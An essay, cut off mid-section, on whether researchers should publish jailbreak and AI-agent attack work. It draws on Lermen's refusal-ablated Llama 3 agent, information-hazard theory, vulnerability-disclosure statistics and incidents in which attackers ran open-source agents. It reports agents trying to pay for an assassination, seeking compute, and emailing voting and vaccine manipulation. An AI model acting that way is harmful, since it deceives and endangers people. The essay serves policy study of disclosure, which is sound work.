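# Publishing jailbreak and agent research: misuse, open-source speed and disclosure

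## What must be decided when safety research produces a working attack?

AI safety researchers build attacks on AI models to test the models' safeguards. When an attack succeeds, the researchers have evidence that developers and the public may need, but also something a criminal could use. They have to decide whether to publish, how much detail to give, which files to release, and whether to warn anyone privately first. Computer-security researchers have argued over these choices for decades, but the debate in machine learning is more recent.

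Many of these attacks target refusals. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, and a *refusal* is a reply that declines a request. A *jailbreak* is an input or sequence of inputs that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests across a whole domain, such as cyberattacks. A developer's options for responding to a jailbreak depend on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can change the safeguards at any time. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot patch or recall the copies. People who have the weights can also use *refusal ablation* instead of a jailbreak, which means editing the parameters so that the model no longer refuses requests.

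### An agent without refusals

A post of 11 May 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, raises most of the issues in dispute. In *Creating unrestricted AI Agents with a refusal-vector ablated Llama 3 70B*, Simon Lermen (2024) took what was then Meta's latest open-weight model, removed its refusals by ablation and connected it to an *agent scaffold*, software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes out a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces its next step. Lermen gave the model a Google search tool, a web browser, an email account and an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet. The post is now titled *Applying refusal-vector ablation to a Llama 3 70B agent*.

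Lermen wrote 15 harmful tasks and 20 benign ones. Most of the benign tasks were questions about recent events, and others were errands, such as writing to a charity to ask for its wallet address. He ran the set on the 70-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter version, each in its original form and with refusals ablated. He detected no refusals from the two ablated models. In one run the agent tried to persuade and pay him to assassinate the US President, and in another it tried to persuade him to rent a cluster of processors for it.

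The unmodified 70B model also performed many of the harmful tasks. It searched for information about Lermen online, found that he was interested in AI safety, and sent him an email citing that interest as a reason not to vote in the next election. In another run, an unmodified model urged him not to get vaccinated. Lermen had only given these models tools and a task, without a jailbreak.

The results are modest evidence of danger. The tasks were few, the emails went to Lermen himself or to mailboxes he had set up, and he had the model grade its own success on the more abstract tasks, a method he admitted a model could easily game. The vaccine email warned of unintended consequences for "our bodies and our AI systems", which suggests that the model's writing was not very persuasive. Lermen's original summary called Llama 3 70B a competent agent. When a commenter doubted this and asked whether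 it could work towards a long-term goal for hours without getting stuck, Lermen replied that he was pretty sure it could not, and he narrowed the claim to tasks that need only short-range planning.

A follow-up that October, *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024), gave firmer figures for the unmodified model. The study used 28 harmful tasks, several of them in simulated mail, wallet and file systems where software could check the outcome. Llama 3.1 70B refused all 28 in ordinary chat, but with tools it completed 18 and refused 7. After ablation, it completed 26 with tools. (The paper's results for the 8B model are inconsistent. According to the text it also completed 18 tasks, but according to a caption it refused most of them.) The researchers concluded that safety training for chat had not carried over well to agents.

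These figures also give a rough estimate of *capability gain*, which is what an attacker can do with a jailbreak, or here an ablated model, that existing tools and models don't already allow. On this small set of tasks, ablation raised the number the 70B agent completed from 18 to 26. A commenter under the original post thought this comparison overstated the gain from ablation, because Meta had also released the base version of the model, which had never been trained to refuse. Lermen replied that base models are erratic and hard to steer, and that Meta had not trained these ones to use tools.

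### "Moving very fast"

Lermen ended the post with a short paragraph on ethics, in which he raised the main objection, that work like his might inspire people to try the same with increasingly dangerous models, including people who would not otherwise have had the idea. He countered that "the open-source community in general is moving very fast". Ablated models were already available on Hugging Face, where developers share models, and one anonymous user claimed to have made an ablated Llama 3 independently. Agent scaffolds were available on GitHub, where programmers share code. Other hobbyists had also noticed how weak the 70B model's safety training was and had found a simple way round it.

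This is an instance of the *counterfactual argument*, which holds that publication adds little risk because others already have the method or soon will. Lermen made both claims. Modified models and scaffolds already existed in May 2024, as anyone could check. The claim that the community moves fast is more of a forecast, and it relies on *rediscovery*, in which someone else finds the same weakness without having read the publication.

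A critic in the comments argued that if the forecast was right and somebody else was about to do the same thing, Lermen could have waited a day or two and let them: "No reason to be the person who burns the last two days." Burning time here means bringing forward the date at which a dangerous capability spreads, which leaves less time to prepare for it. The critic added that the complaint would be better aimed at much earlier work, but that each person can only change their own contribution.

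Lermen replied that he had taken into account that the models and scaffolds were public, but conceded that the post "might still give it more exposure". He asked whether it was wrong to report that a model performs unethical tasks when he had only added a scaffold and had not tried to get round its safety training. He wanted to show people how far the technology had come, prepare them for such agents, and perhaps make AI companies more careful about their releases, and he did not regard the post as alignment research. The critic did not dispute that his marginal contribution was low or that the work could be useful, but repeated the narrower point about not burning days by saying things one could leave unsaid.

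The two mostly agreed on the facts. To make the critic's point precise, suppose somebody else would have published an equivalent agent *T* days later. Lermen's post then gave wrongdoers at most *T* extra days with such an agent, so if *T* is two, the harm is small. But defenders also gained at most *T* days of warning, provided the other publication would have warned them equally well. A fast open-source community therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing, so its speed alone cannot justify publishing first.

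A hobbyist who uploads modified weights might not warn anybody, while Lermen wrote up his tests for an audience that included people who work on safety. Nobody else was likely to give some of his warning soon. Delaying it by two days would still have made it only slightly less useful, and if many researchers each waited two days, the delays would add up to a good deal more than two days.

Waiting also keeps options open, because a researcher can always publish later but cannot take back a released file. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, use the term "access ratchet" to describe how people can rarely reverse the increase in access once a technology has become easy to use. They were writing about faked images, audio, video and text, but the same mechanism applies to modified weights.

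Lermen also replied that barriers to entry fall as models become stronger, because a user will be able to ask the model to build its own scaffold. He said the user could even give a model a paper on refusal ablation and have it remove its own safeguards. He estimated that an agent able to attack a Russian military-industrial facility and frame US intelligence for it was about twelve months away, but did not explain how he reached that figure.

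If he was right about the barriers, his post made little difference to who could eventually build such an agent. But the same argument raises a problem for later papers, because a written method does limited harm only while following it takes skill. Once a model can read a paper and carry out the steps, publishing the full procedure is much like publishing software, and withholding the code holds back less than it used to.

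### The idea, the method and the tool

Lermen and his critic were partly talking about different things, because a publication can give a wrongdoer the idea for an attack, the method for carrying it out, or a ready-made tool. "It was already public" is a much better answer to worries about the method and the tool than to worries about the idea.

The usual vocabulary for this comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of his many types bear on attack research:

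- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the thing is possible can be a help in itself.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at a potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already known.

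In attack research, the data are mostly *artefacts*, meaning anything usable that the research produces, such as prompts, code, datasets, modified weights or a sufficiently exact written procedure. Bostrom's data hazard therefore covers both the detailed method and the finished tool, which makes the category too coarse for a researcher deciding what to release. Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted his scheme to machine learning and separated the two. In their version, research poses a product hazard if it produces software that people can use directly for harm, and a data hazard if it produces detailed information or outputs that create a risk of harm.

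They also matched each hazard to the people it helps. Finished software helps people with minimal technical skill or too little motivation to build anything themselves. Detailed information helps people who have some skill but no access to good researchers. Attention helps people who had not realised that a new technology could serve their ends. A method can be public long before a usable tool exists. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that people could generate fairly realistic synthetic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it without expertise. An author who points out that a method is public has therefore not shown that a usable tool is already available.

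Lermen's defence is good on the method, because he took refusal ablation from other researchers' published work and readers could learn it there too. It is nearly as good on the tool, since ablated models and scaffolds were both available for download, but he pointed to these parts separately and then joined them. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that look innocent become dangerous in combination. Neither an ablated chat model nor an ordinary scaffold by itself sends anyone an offer of money for a killing. Joining them takes some programming, but people in the open-source world could already do it, so this gap in the defence is probably narrow.

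The defence that the information was already public does not work for the idea itself, because Bostrom's definition of attention hazards includes public information. He argues that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary has to find out which are promising. Anyone who singles out an especially potent one shortens that search, even if every detail has been in print for years. A reader of Lermen's post who had thought of Llama 3 only as a chat program learned that it could write to strangers and pay them, and saw examples of it trying. Lermen effectively grants this point in his concession about exposure.

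Neither Lermen nor the critic measured how much harm the added attention could do. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest some factors to consider. Wrongdoers who already use closely related methods are likely to notice a new capability on their own, so one more post would have little effect. A convincing demonstration by a credible third party can matter more, because a fraudster may have to persuade a superior that a technique works before anyone pays for it. Lermen's demonstration was weak for that purpose because its emails were clumsy and its tasks were short. The same write-up of a much more capable agent would be more persuasive, even if the agent's parts were just as public.

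An attention hazard is hard to remove by staying silent. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. Ovadya and Whittlestone advise care in talking to the press about possible misuse, but they also observe that public concern may be what makes companies build defences. Lermen's post was meant to draw attention to how far agents had come, and it could not do so without also informing people who might misuse them.

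Lermen's most useful finding, that an unmodified Llama performs harmful tasks once it has tools, can be reported without ablated weights or attack code. A developer can act on it, for instance by adding agent tasks to safety training, but a wrongdoer can also learn from it that he may not need a jailbreak. An author can withhold the artefacts and still give the warning, as Lermen had done with the modified weights from an earlier project, but he cannot do so without revealing the idea.

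Some people on the same forum thought this was reason enough to stop. Nine days before Lermen's post, Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that practically all ideas about AI are potentially dangerous to spread. She reasoned that a safe superintelligence is harder to build than an arbitrary one, and that more people, with more resources, are working on the easier task. Even a defensive insight is therefore likely to help them more than it helps the people working on safety. Her claim is much broader than that of the critic, who asked only for a short delay, and it would rule out most safety research along with Lermen's.

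Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards and does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, but he thought that in many cases the best response to such a hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist. Ignorance has its own dangers, and secrecy policies have often served special interests. He also described a *norm hazard*, the risk that convenient exceptions weaken fragile norms of truthful reporting. He left room for milder measures between full publication and secrecy, such as investing less in certain discoveries or choosing a publication's format carefully.

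When to publish is a separate choice, and it depends heavily on the kind of model. *Coordinated disclosure* means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it, then publishing after an agreed period, the *embargo*, that gives them time to do so. The developer of a hosted model can use the embargo to change the safeguards for every user at once. Meta could not have done this for the copies of Llama 3 that people had already downloaded. A private report from Lermen could at most have influenced later releases, and the critic's day or two would have delayed the spread of the idea without giving anyone time to repair the model.

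## Do attacks increase after a weakness is published?

Lermen and his critic could only guess how much harm a publication does, but software security researchers have been counting attacks before and after disclosure for more than twenty years. They can do this because publicly known software flaws generally have an entry with a disclosure date in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and attack logs can be matched to those entries.

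Most of the studies found that attacks rise soon after disclosure, but their estimates of the increase differ. The rise alone doesn't show whether disclosure does harm overall, because disclosure can also prompt the software's vendor to release a *patch* (a fix for the flaw) and users to protect themselves.

### Why the direction is not obvious

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out a small economic model of the attacker's choice. Suppose a share *n* of computers has a certain flaw, and the owners of a share *θ* of those have patched it. An attack on a random computer then succeeds with probability *n*(1 − *θ*). If each success is worth *ρ* to the attacker, each attempt costs *c*, and a working *exploit* (code that makes use of the flaw) costs a fixed amount *C*₀, then an attacker who launches *k*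 attacks can expect a profit of

*ρkn*(1 − *θ*) − *ck* − *C*₀.

This grows in a straight line with *k*, so anyone who finds it worth attacking at all will launch as many attacks as he has capacity for. Call that number *κ*. Skilled programmers have a low *C*₀ and novices a high one, and only those whose *C*₀ is below *κ*[*ρn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*] will attack. With *N* potential attackers, of whom a share *m* know about the flaw and a share *F* have a low enough *C*₀, the total is

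attacks = *N* × *m* × *κ* × *F*.

Publication immediately raises *m*. It may also make exploits cheaper to obtain, which raises *F*. But users who hear about the flaw take precautions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed and lowers *F*. A patch protects everyone who installs it but also shows attackers where the flaw was. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the researchers turned to data.

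The researchers used traffic from 14 *honeypots*, computers put online only to record attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly all of its traffic is suspect, and the data doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting an attack. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from the catalogue and searched nine weeks of traffic, spread between November 2002 and December 2003, for attempts to exploit them. They then compared the change in attacks on flaws that became public with the change over the same period in attacks on flaws that were still secret.

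Publishing a secret flaw added 0.74 attacks per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per day, and publishing a flaw together with its patch added 0.25.

This design is better than a plain before-and-after count. The flaws that stayed secret show whether attacks were rising anyway. Comparing each flaw with itself over time removes fixed differences such as severity, which would otherwise distort the result because severe flaws attract both publicity and attackers. But the design can't rule out that attacks sometimes lead to publication. If somebody publishes a flaw because attackers have started to use it, attacks will rise around the publication date whether or not publication helped anyone.

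The size of the effects is also uncertain, because only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. When Arora and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for lasting differences between flaws, publication was still associated with 0.11 more attacks per computer per day, but patched flaws drew more attacks than unpatched public ones, the reverse of the simple comparison. Another model, which accounted for the time since publication and patching, reversed this again. In one simulation from that model, publication raises attacks on a typical flaw from about 5 a day to about 5.2, while in another a patch removes about 31 a day. Attacks rise in every version when a secret flaw becomes public, but I would not rely on these numbers for much else.

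One smaller result suggests that patches may speed up attacks. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was made public with a patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. The researchers' explanation is that attackers learn from the patch how to write the exploit and expect many users to be slow to install it.

### The hundred-thousandfold increase

Honeypots miss attacks aimed at particular organisations. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) instead used data from 11 million real computers running the security company Symantec's products. They studied *zero-day attacks*, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. Nobody knows to look for these attacks at the time, so the researchers worked backwards from flaws that had since become public. They found the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus software had linked to those flaws, then searched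 old download records for the files' first appearance.

The researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were zero-days. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, and for eight of them the researchers found three affected machines or fewer.

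After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Criminals often repackage the same exploit to get past antivirus software, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this could explain so large an increase in files. They thought it more likely that other malware had adopted exploits that had already worked in real attacks.

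The upper figure needs considerable caution. The researchers counted downloads of known malicious files before the disclosure date and antivirus detections after it. The download records cover only executable programs, while the antivirus records also cover exploits hidden in documents. The search for earlier attacks could also completely miss an attacker who altered the file for each victim. These gaps make the count before disclosure too low. The change of method could easily account for a factor of 2, but a factor of 100,000 would require an enormous undercount. The study also had no comparison group. Two of the most heavily exploited flaws were used by worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, so a single attacker's decision could produce a huge number of detections.

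Attackers also react to a disclosure before it happens. Bilge and Dumitras mention the exploit file used in the 2011 attack on the security company RSA. Someone sent it to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as possible. In such a case, the approaching disclosure increases attacks in the "before" period, so comparing attacks before and after disclosure misses that part of its effect.

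Even with these problems, the study is relevant to the counterfactual argument. For each of the 18 flaws, some attackers already had the method, but there seem to have been very few of them, and many more attacks followed once it was public. An author who knows that somebody has found a weakness therefore still has to ask how many people have found it and whether they are sharing it.

The increase in attacks after disclosure has to be weighed against the attacks in the months before it, when victims were nearly defenceless because nobody could patch the flaw and antivirus programs could not recognise the exploit by its signature. Disclosure exposed many more people to attack, but they could now do something about it. Attack counts also ignore how much damage each attack does, and a few stealthy intrusions into well-chosen organisations may do more damage than thousands of clumsy attempts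 on home computers.

### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

A researcher who finds a flaw usually chooses between telling everybody at once (*full disclosure*) and coordinated disclosure, not between publication and permanent silence. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), which calls coordinated disclosure *limited disclosure*, compared the two using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms.

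After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total number of attacks was about the same whether or not a flaw was fully disclosed, but attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended earlier, so they were concentrated in a shorter period.

In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the two researchers warn against concluding that limited disclosure is better. They argue that attackers drop an exploit when it stops working, so the early end of attacks under full disclosure suggests that it also gets defences in place faster. This is plausible, but they infer it from what attackers did, and the alerts don't directly record when firms patched. An equal number of attacks also doesn't mean equal harm, because attacks that arrive before the defences are more likely to succeed, and under full disclosure they reached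 more targets.

The comparison also has a selection problem. People choose how to disclose a flaw, and they may be more likely to publish immediately when it looks serious or the vendor has ignored them. Attackers also prefer serious flaws. Statistical controls can correct only for recorded differences, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the flaws themselves rather than how people disclosed them.

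*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also found that full disclosure had a greater effect when many other flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy. If so, publishing during a quieter period may do less harm.

Supporters of full disclosure have always accepted that it brings attacks, and as Bilge and Dumitras point out, they count on those attacks to make vendors patch. There is some evidence that this works. In an earlier paper cited by Arora and colleagues, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2005) used records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and publishes advisories. They concluded that vendors release patches earlier when disclosure comes early, and earlier still when CERT/CC discloses the flaw. This supports making publication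 a credible threat, which is compatible with giving the vendor some time first. In a theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu (2004) similarly concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is the best policy.

A patch does nothing until somebody installs it, and much of the problem is getting people to do so. According to Bilge and Dumitras, a typical Windows user of the time had to manage 14 different update mechanisms. Of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied, 58% were still detecting attacks when they wrote the paper, in some cases years after disclosure.

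### Descriptions, exploit code and time to exploitation

"Disclosure" in these studies can mean a short advisory or a working exploit that anyone can download, and the difference matters to a researcher deciding whether to release code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) separates the two by recording three dates for each flaw: when its description became public, when exploit code first became public, and when public evidence of a real attack first appeared. The paper treats public code as a measure of the supply of attack technology and real attacks as a measure of its use. It describes the link between them as loose, because attackers never use many of the flaws that have public code, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

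Published code could still have some effect on attacks, even if the link is loose. Measuring that effect would require comparing flaws with equally detailed descriptions, some with published code and some without, and checking whether attacks tend to follow the code's release. None of the studies described here does this, and it is often impossible because the code and the description come out together. Bilge and Dumitras could find a public release date for exploit code for only four of their 18 flaws, and in each case it was within a day of disclosure. Attackers had already been using working exploits for those four flaws for 8 to 30 months, so the public code gave the original attackers nothing new, though it may have helped the many who came after them.

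*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports a study in which Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 catalogue entries and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. Half of this code appeared within two days of disclosure, but a minority of exploits came out very late, which raised the mean to 91 days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* gives similar, more recent shares, with between 2.25% and 4.75% of entries having public exploit code by late October 2026.

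Those intervals end when code is published, not when attacks begin. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* reports work on attacks by Charrier and Weiner, who tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. The average time to exploitation was five days. They considered this conservative, because victims and security firms rarely publish the date of a first attack, or give only the month or quarter. Bilge and Dumitras had found a slower pace for 2008 to 2011, when 42% of the flaws that were eventually exploited were first attacked within 30 days of disclosure.

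The figures of 16 or 40 days in 2003 and five days in 2023 don't establish a trend because the samples are too different. One comes from 14 honeypots and another from incident investigations. The five-day figure also doesn't predict how soon a newly published flaw will be exploited, since it covers only flaws that were exploited, and most never are. It describes 2023, so it is too old to show how fast attackers work with current AI systems.

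In that sample, 97 of the 138 flaws, or 70%, were zero-days. Publication cannot have given the first attackers the idea for these, so a policy of silence would not have prevented the first attacks. Publication may still have brought in other attackers, as it seems to have done for the 18 flaws in Symantec's data.

### The al-Zawahiri memo

All of this evidence concerns people who already attack computers and watch for new flaws, so we can learn little from it about attention hazards. The evidence for those is mostly anecdotal, and the best-known anecdote is about biological weapons.

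In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief. He remarked that, despite the weapons' danger, his side had become aware of them only because the enemy kept expressing concern about how simply people could make them from easily available materials. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer that al-Qaeda had used in Kabul and published a translation in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

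This is about the best evidence one could hope for that attention hazards exist. A dangerous reader told a colleague in private that public warnings had drawn his attention to a weapon, and he had no obvious reason to make this up. The existence of biological weapons was already well known, but he had noticed people saying that they were *easy to make*.

Al-Zawahiri's account is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or of how much the warnings mattered in the end. He was arguing for a weapons programme, and the enemy's fear helped his case. His account may also be too simple. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground four years earlier, and the attack was reported worldwide, so al-Qaeda would probably have thought of such weapons eventually without the experts' warnings. We also don't have memos from groups that read the same warnings and did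 nothing, or a count of the attacks that failed because the warnings had led someone to prepare.

Al-Qaeda did act on the idea. It recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with a biology degree, and set up a laboratory near Kandahar to work on anthrax. The US-led invasion of Afghanistan ended this work in late 2001. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work had been further along than American intelligence had believed before the war, but there is no public evidence that the group ever produced a usable biological weapon, and it never carried out an attack with one. The warnings may have prompted this attempt, but the materials and skill were harder to get than the idea, and the attempt had not succeeded after more than two years.

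### What carries over to AI

For many jailbreaks that second barrier is low. Reusing a software exploit usually takes some work, because the attacker has to find machines with the flaw and often adapt the code. A jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste into a chat window. In the 2006 model, publishing the exact text brings the fixed cost *C*₀ close to zero, and nearly every wrongdoer who hears of it can use it. Attempts should then rise more steeply than they would for a typical software flaw. Publishing only a general description leaves *C*₀ higher, because the reader still has to work out a prompt that succeeds. The difference between a description and an exploit therefore probably matters at least as much for jailbreaks as it does for software.

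The harm the attempts do depends on *ρ*, the value of a success to the attacker. Somebody who breaks into a computer gets whatever is on it, but a jailbreak gets the attacker an answer or some work from the model, which is worth little if a search engine or an ablated open-weight model would have provided the same.

Patching differs even more between software and hosted models. In software, *θ* rises slowly as millions of users install the fix, and attackers exploit the delay. The developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, taking *θ* from zero to one. Attackers also have no patch to download and study, although they can test the updated model and try to infer what changed. Attacks that would continue for years against desktop software could end on the day of the update.

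This assumes that the fix works. A software patch can remove a specific programming error, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave close variants of it open, in which case *θ* is between zero and one for all users together. It also assumes that the developer has a fix ready. If the researcher publishes first, attackers can exploit the weakness with almost no effort until the update.

With an open-weight model, *θ* stays at zero for every copy whose user does not want a fix, and a wrongdoer has no reason to want one. Mitra and Ransbotham could argue that full disclosure ends attacks sooner by speeding up defences, but these downloaded copies have no update to speed up.

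I think the comparison with software tends to hide another difference, which is who is at risk. A software advisory warns the people who run the flawed program, who are usually the ones at risk. But the victim of a fraud written with a jailbroken model may never have used the model, so telling its users about the jailbreak does not protect him.

Research on attacks against language models has adopted only some of the practices of software security. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers in the field were in effect closed-source, and argued that this can leave defenders at a disadvantage. If a paper describes an attack without code, well-meaning researchers have to rebuild it before they can test their systems, and attackers may use the delay, although they have to rebuild it too. Which side loses more time depends on who is quicker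 and whether the developer already has the code privately. None of the software studies measured this for AI.

AI developers could measure some of this better than Symantec could. A company that keeps its users' conversations can search them for a jailbreak after learning of it, and count its uses before and after publication using the same method. That would avoid the change of method that makes the hundred-thousandfold figure hard to interpret. Outsiders don't have those records and have to rely on the incidents that companies and investigators choose to report.

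## Have attackers used published jailbreaks and open-source agents?

Companies and investigators have caught attackers running open-source agents against real organisations, and attackers routinely use jailbreaks. There is much less evidence that publishing a jailbreak or agent made any of these attacks possible. None of the investigations described here links an academic paper to harm, and the most damaging intrusions they covered relied on commercial AI products.

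To hold a publication responsible, an investigator would need to show that the attacker had the artefact, used it on a real target and did damage with it, and that the attack would have been less successful without it. Investigators can often tell from files on a captured server whether the attacker had the artefact. Damage is harder to trace to one tool, and nobody has compared the attack with and without the artefact in any of these cases.

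### Hexstrike, from forum talk to use

The evidence about one agent, Hexstrike, has become firmer over time. Mohammad Osama released its code on GitHub in 2025. Hexstrike connects a language model to about 150 existing security tools and lets the model choose which to run. In iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Osama said he had built it for defenders, researchers and *red teams* (people who look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems by attacking them with its permission).

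In September 2025 the security company Check Point (2025) warned that, within hours of Hexstrike's release, criminals had started discussing how to use it against newly discovered flaws. These included some in Citrix NetScaler, which many organisations use to manage access to their networks. Check Point's evidence was screenshots of forum posts by people who said they were attackers. It repeated their claim that Hexstrike cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to under ten minutes. Amit Weigman, a director at the company, told iTnews that a task which might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes". That is a weaker claim, because an attack started in ten minutes may take much longer to complete.

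Nobody had independently verified what Hexstrike could do. Reporters at iTnews installed it, connected it to Anthropic's Claude and had it gather information about websites, which showed that the software ran but not that it could break into anything. Check Point described the Citrix flaws as zero-days. If so, some attackers already had exploits for them, and a rise in attacks on NetScaler that month would be weak evidence that attackers were using Hexstrike.

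Better evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which can see how attackers use the company's Gemini models. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how APT31, a hacking group based in China, asked Gemini for help finding ways into specific American organisations. APT31 claimed to be a security researcher trying out Hexstrike. Google thought this scenario was fabricated, so it is unclear how much of the trial was real. A public tool with many legitimate users can give attackers a cover story even if they never run it.

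The same team investigated Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers advertised a private, purpose-built model for writing malware. It actually ran on commercial models, including Gemini, connected to four open-source packages, including Hexstrike. Somebody had certainly used published code in a criminal product. But Google did not identify any victims of Xanthorox's customers, and it shut down the service's accounts on its platform.

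The strongest case appeared in the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). An attacker with suspected links to China turned two open-source agents, Strix and Hexstrike, on a technology company in Japan and a well-known cybersecurity platform in East Asia. Hexstrike kept a running record of the systems each target exposed to the internet and used its own reasoning to switch between reconnaissance tools. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real.

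Google described only this search for weaknesses and did not say whether it led to a break-in or stolen data. The case shows that attackers have used published agents on real targets, but it is unclear how much the agents helped, because ordinary scanning software already automates much of reconnaissance and a capable attacker would have had it. Google thought the combination could let attackers search for weaknesses on a larger scale with little human oversight. That is plausible, but Google gave no figures for the time saved.

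Check Point's warning looks better supported in hindsight, because Google reported an operation about eight months after the forum posts. The posts alone could not have shown that this would happen, since many tools that criminals discuss are probably never used in an operation.

### An attacker who may not have needed a jailbreak

In 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker's scripts, target lists, passwords for AI services and session logs on the open internet, which gave it an unusually complete view of the attacker's work. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, was running an open-source agent scaffold called Hermes Agent with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and controlled it through Telegram messages. One of these messages led the agent to start a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed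 the files.

Hermes Agent can load *skills*, packages of instructions for particular jobs. The attacker had three for offensive work. Two were custom-made, and the third, for jailbreaking language models, came with Hermes Agent. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a confirmed attacker having a published jailbreak.

According to the log of a session on 7 May 2026, after receiving its first task the agent downloaded public exploit code for a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and found 84 Langflow installations online. The exploit failed because it depended on settings that the target did not have. The agent then searched GitHub for recent exploits, sorted them by how many users had starred them, and chose one for n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. It reasoned that the exploit's 258 stars suggested wide use.

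There were 25,209 n8n installations in China alone. The agent sampled about 100 and found three running vulnerable versions, but it failed again because the exploit needed a form that anyone could open, and their forms required a login. It scanned more than 50 other targets and found no open forms. The recovered log ends there, with no successful break-ins.

The attacker's confirmed successes came from separate manual work. The attacker used a Citrix NetScaler flaw to take data from three organisations and a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, to run commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 described these as conventional operations.

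Unit 42 listed the jailbreaking skill as available but did not report any use of it. The attacker may well not have needed it, because in the steps that Unit 42 reconstructed, DeepSeek planned and attempted attacks without any refusal that the attacker had to overcome. Unit 42 believed that the attacker chose DeepSeek for its minimal safety controls.

The jailbreak would have been more useful with the Western models that the attacker also tried. Unit 42 found only connection tests in the history of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. So the attacker had a ready-made jailbreak on the same machine but apparently still found it easier to use a permissive model. This is some evidence that attackers can use permissive models instead of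 jailbreaks, but it comes from one person and is incomplete. The attacker had also given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where they developed exploits, including those for the successful attacks. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it could not tell whether Codex had helped.

In this campaign, published exploit code mattered more than the published jailbreak. The agent took its exploits from GitHub and chose between them partly by popularity. This is an unusually visible attention hazard, because other people's interest in an exploit steered the agent towards its next targets. The attacker also copied a researcher's demonstration of a flaw in Palo Alto's own firewall software. That code contained placeholder values and could not work as published. Unit 42 found no sign that the attacker had repaired or run it.

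Unit 42 concluded that autonomous attacks are viable and that these had failed by a narrow margin. The first claim is fair for finding and selecting targets, which the agent did quickly and without help. But the margin looks wider than Unit 42 suggests, because a login page or the lack of an open form stopped the agent on every n8n target it tried, and it never found a way around them. A better model might have found one, or moved on to a third product and succeeded.

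### Prototypes and download counts

Some widely repeated evidence of misuse turns out to be research. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found what it called the first known AI-powered *ransomware*, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ESET had found samples of the program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock used in an attack, but news outlets reported it as a new kind of criminal weapon.

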